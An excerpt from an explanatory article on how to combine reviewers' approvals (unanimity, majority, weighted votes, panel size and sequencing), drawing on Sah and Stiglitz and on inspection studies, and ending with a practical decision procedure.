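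If 1% of items are faulty, the odds that an item is sound start at 99 to one. Each approval multiplies these odds by 0.65/0.15, or 4.3, and each rejection multiplies them by 0.35/0.85, or 0.41. An item with two approvals and one rejection therefore has odds of about 770 to one, and it should be passed if passing a faulty item is less than about 770 times as harmful as rejecting a sound one. With one approval and two rejections, the odds are about 73 to one.

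The all-must-approve rule is therefore best if an escape is more than about 770 times as harmful as rejecting a sound item, and majority rule is best if it is between 73 and 770 times as harmful. Between about seven and 73 times, one approval should be enough, and below that it would be better to pass everything without review. If 10% of items were faulty, the limits of 770 and 73 would fall to about 70 and seven, because there would be more faults for a stricter rule to stop.

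*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) applies this kind of reasoning to whole organisations. In what it calls a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any one unit can approve a project, even if another has rejected it. A polyarchy accepts more of the good projects and more of the bad ones than a hierarchy does.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies committees in which every member reviews every project and a minimum number must approve. Sah and Stiglitz found that a committee should require more approvals when more of the projects are bad or when bad projects do more damage. When the committee gains a member, the required number of approvals should rise by less than one. If reviewers are as likely to reject a good project as to approve a bad one, the required number should rise by one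 for every two new members.

They also find that when the mix of projects improves, a hierarchy should have fewer levels, because each level mostly adds wrong rejections, and a polyarchy should have more units, because each unit gives good projects another chance.

Sah and Stiglitz assume that all reviewers are equally able and that their error rates don't depend on how the reviews are structured. In the experiments, people checked less carefully when they had a partner, which suggests that the second assumption is often wrong.

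### How many reviewers to use

Sah and Stiglitz point out that an organisation could make almost perfect decisions with enough reviewers, so the cost of reviewing limits their number. Another reviewer is worth adding if the harm from the faults they would stop exceeds the cost of their time plus the value lost when they wrongly reject sound items.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 payments are faulty and every reviewer must approve a payment. Each reviewer catches 80% of faulty payments and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. A review costs £1, a wrong rejection £50 and a faulty payment that gets through £20,000. If errors are independent, four faulty payments and about 8,900 sound ones get past the first two reviewers. A third reviewer would stop 3.2 of the four on average, saving £64,000. This reviewer would add about £9,000 in review costs and £22,000 in wrong rejections, so the third review is worthwhile.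 A fourth reviewer would save less than £13,000 and cost nearly £30,000.

A third reviewer may not be worth the cost if the faults that get past two reviewers are harder to find. If the third reviewer caught only 35% of those four payments, the saving would be £28,000, less than the £31,000 cost. The calculation should therefore use the next reviewer's catch rate on faults the others have missed.

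Delay also matters. If three reviewers each take a day, they need three days to approve a payment when they work in turn, but only one when they work at the same time. Working at the same time also means reviewing some payments that an earlier reviewer would have stopped. In this example that adds only about 16p per payment, because reviewers reject so few payments that nearly all of them would reach the third person anyway. With reviewers as strict as the weapons inspectors, it would add almost one extra review per item.

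### Reviewers of unequal skill

Maisano and colleagues compared decision rules for five hypothetical inspectors of luxury clothing, ranging from two experts to a nervous beginner. In their middle scenario, the inspectors wrongly reject 6% to 30% of good garments and miss 5.5% to 44.5% of defective ones. The company inspects three garments from each lot and accepts the lot if no more than one seems defective.

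Maisano and colleagues calculate that a sound garment has only a 34% chance of getting all five inspectors' approval. The company will accept a flawless lot only 26% of the time if every inspector must approve each garment, but 99% of the time if a majority decides. The researchers conclude that majority rule works well even when inspectors make fairly frequent errors, and that requiring unanimity makes sense only when errors are very rare.

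Maisano and colleagues judged each rule by how closely its decisions matched those of inspectors who never made mistakes. A company that cared mainly about keeping faulty garments from getting through could reach a different conclusion, because one faulty garment in 15 passes under majority rule, but only one in 6,000 passes when all five inspectors must approve. Both figures assume that inspectors make errors independently, which the researchers acknowledge may not be true.

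Majority rule also makes poor use of these five inspectors. Together they miss 6.7% of faulty garments, while one of the experts working alone misses 5.5%. Dropping the two weakest inspectors and taking a majority of the other three cuts the share of missed faulty garments to 2.8%, while wrong rejections rise only slightly, from 4.3% to 4.6%.

*Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) proves that the best voting committee consists of the most accurate people available. If a committee left out someone more accurate than one of its members, swapping the two would improve it. The proof doesn't show how many people to include.

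Voting can waste a great deal of skill. Suppose three reviewers are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, whether the item is faulty or sound. The majority is right if the best reviewer is right and at least one colleague agrees, or if the best reviewer is wrong and both colleagues are right:

0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 79%.

The organisation would do better to let the best reviewer decide alone.

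*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) works out how much weight each vote should have. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) sets out the assumptions that reviewers err independently and that half of all items are faulty. Here, both kinds of error also count equally, and each reviewer's probability *p* of being right is the same for faulty and sound items.

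Take any pattern of votes. If the item is sound, everyone who approved it was right and everyone who rejected it was wrong. If it is faulty, the reverse is true. Multiplying the probabilities for each case and dividing one by the other gives the odds that the item is sound. These odds are the product of *p*/(1 − *p*) for everyone who approved, divided by the same product for everyone who rejected. The best decision is to approve if the odds are above one. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each vote has a weight of

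ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

and the side with the larger total wins. No other rule does better under these assumptions, because this one always chooses the more probable answer.

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so outvoting the stronger reviewer takes at least six of the weaker ones. If the 90% reviewer has two colleagues who are each right more than 75% of the time, a simple majority of the three is right more often than the 90% reviewer alone. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* sets out more generally when the best rule is a simple majority, a single expert or something in between.

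Real reviewers make errors at different rates on faulty and sound items, so their approvals and rejections need separate weights. For a reviewer with catch rate *c* and false rejection rate *f*, an approval adds ln((1 − *f*)/(1 − *c*)) to the total and a rejection subtracts ln(*c*/*f*). In the clothing example, an approval has a weight of 2.8 if it comes from the expert who misses the fewest faults and 0.6 if it comes from the beginner.

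If half the garments are faulty and both kinds of error are equally bad, a plain majority vote of all five inspectors gets 5.5% of garments wrong, and the best weighted vote gets 3.6% wrong. A plain majority of the best three inspectors gets 3.7% wrong, so leaving out the two weakest gives nearly all the benefit of weighting. Many organisations would find dropping two inspectors easier to explain to their staff than weighted votes.

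Weights also depend on test scores, which can be misleading. Someone who answers all 20 test cases correctly gets an infinite weight and can overrule any number of colleagues. Adding one right and one wrong answer to the score, as a uniform prior does, reduces the weight to 3.0. For very short tests, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a simpler weight, the share of correct answers minus one half. It is always finite, but it gives a single outstanding reviewer less weight than their skill justifies.

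*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about rough weights, finding that weights with random errors can make almost any group of incompetent voters reliable. However, Condorcet's theorem applies as the number of voters grows without limit, so this result gives little reason to expect the same from a panel of three.

### Reviewers who adjust their strictness

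All of these comparisons hold each reviewer's strictness fixed. *The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986) instead used a computer program to find the best incentives for each of two inspectors, then compared ways of combining the inspectors. The choice of method changed the system's performance by only 5% to 10%. Two inspectors were better than one, and better inspectors gave better results.

Changing strictness can compensate for most of the difference between rules. If the weapons inspectors could be made stricter or more lenient with no change in skill, their employer could aim to pass 72% of good parts under every rule. Under the bell-curve model, one inspector would then pass 20% of defective parts. Three inspectors would pass 10% if one approval were enough, 8% if all had to approve and 6% if a majority decided. With strictness fixed, the share of defective parts passed ranged from 0.3% to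 39% across the three rules.

Having three reviewers therefore matters more than which rule they follow, if they can adjust to it. But they may not adjust by the right amount, or at all, so an organisation that changes its rule should retest its reviewers.

*The Two-Inspector Problem* also accounted for the prevalence effect, which lowers catch rates at each successive inspection. Suppose 10% of items are faulty and the first reviewer catches 80% of faults and wrongly rejects 5% of sound items. Only about 2.3% of the items that reach the second reviewer are faulty. If this lowers an equally skilled second reviewer's catch rate from 80% to 70%, then 6% of faults escape instead of 4%. If the second reviewer has only become more lenient, their false rejection rate should also fall, from 5% to about 2.5%.

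These results come from a model, not from observations of inspectors at work. They are a reason not to spend months choosing between rules, but they don't show that a particular pair of reviewers will adjust well.

### A decision procedure

1. Establish whether the reviewers do different jobs or look for the same faults. If they do different jobs, start with the weakest step and compare the cost of training, replacing or checking that person. Add a repair check only if the step's reliability is below *cr*/(*cr* + *fb*).
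2. If they look for the same faults, estimate the cost of an escape, a wrong rejection, a review and a day's delay. Rough figures are often enough, since the best rule for the weapons inspectors changed only when the relative cost of an escape changed about tenfold.
3. Rank the reviewers by their test results, after allowing for luck. Add them one at a time, best first, until the next one would cost more than they save.
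4. Use the odds to choose how many must approve. If skill varies widely, compare the result with a smaller panel and with the best reviewer alone.
5. Have reviewers work in turn if reviews are expensive and many items fail early. Have them work at the same time if the delay would cost more than the extra reviews.
6. Tell the reviewers which rule applies and what each kind of error costs. Then send seeded faults and sound items through the new arrangement before relying on it, because people may change how strictly or carefully they check.
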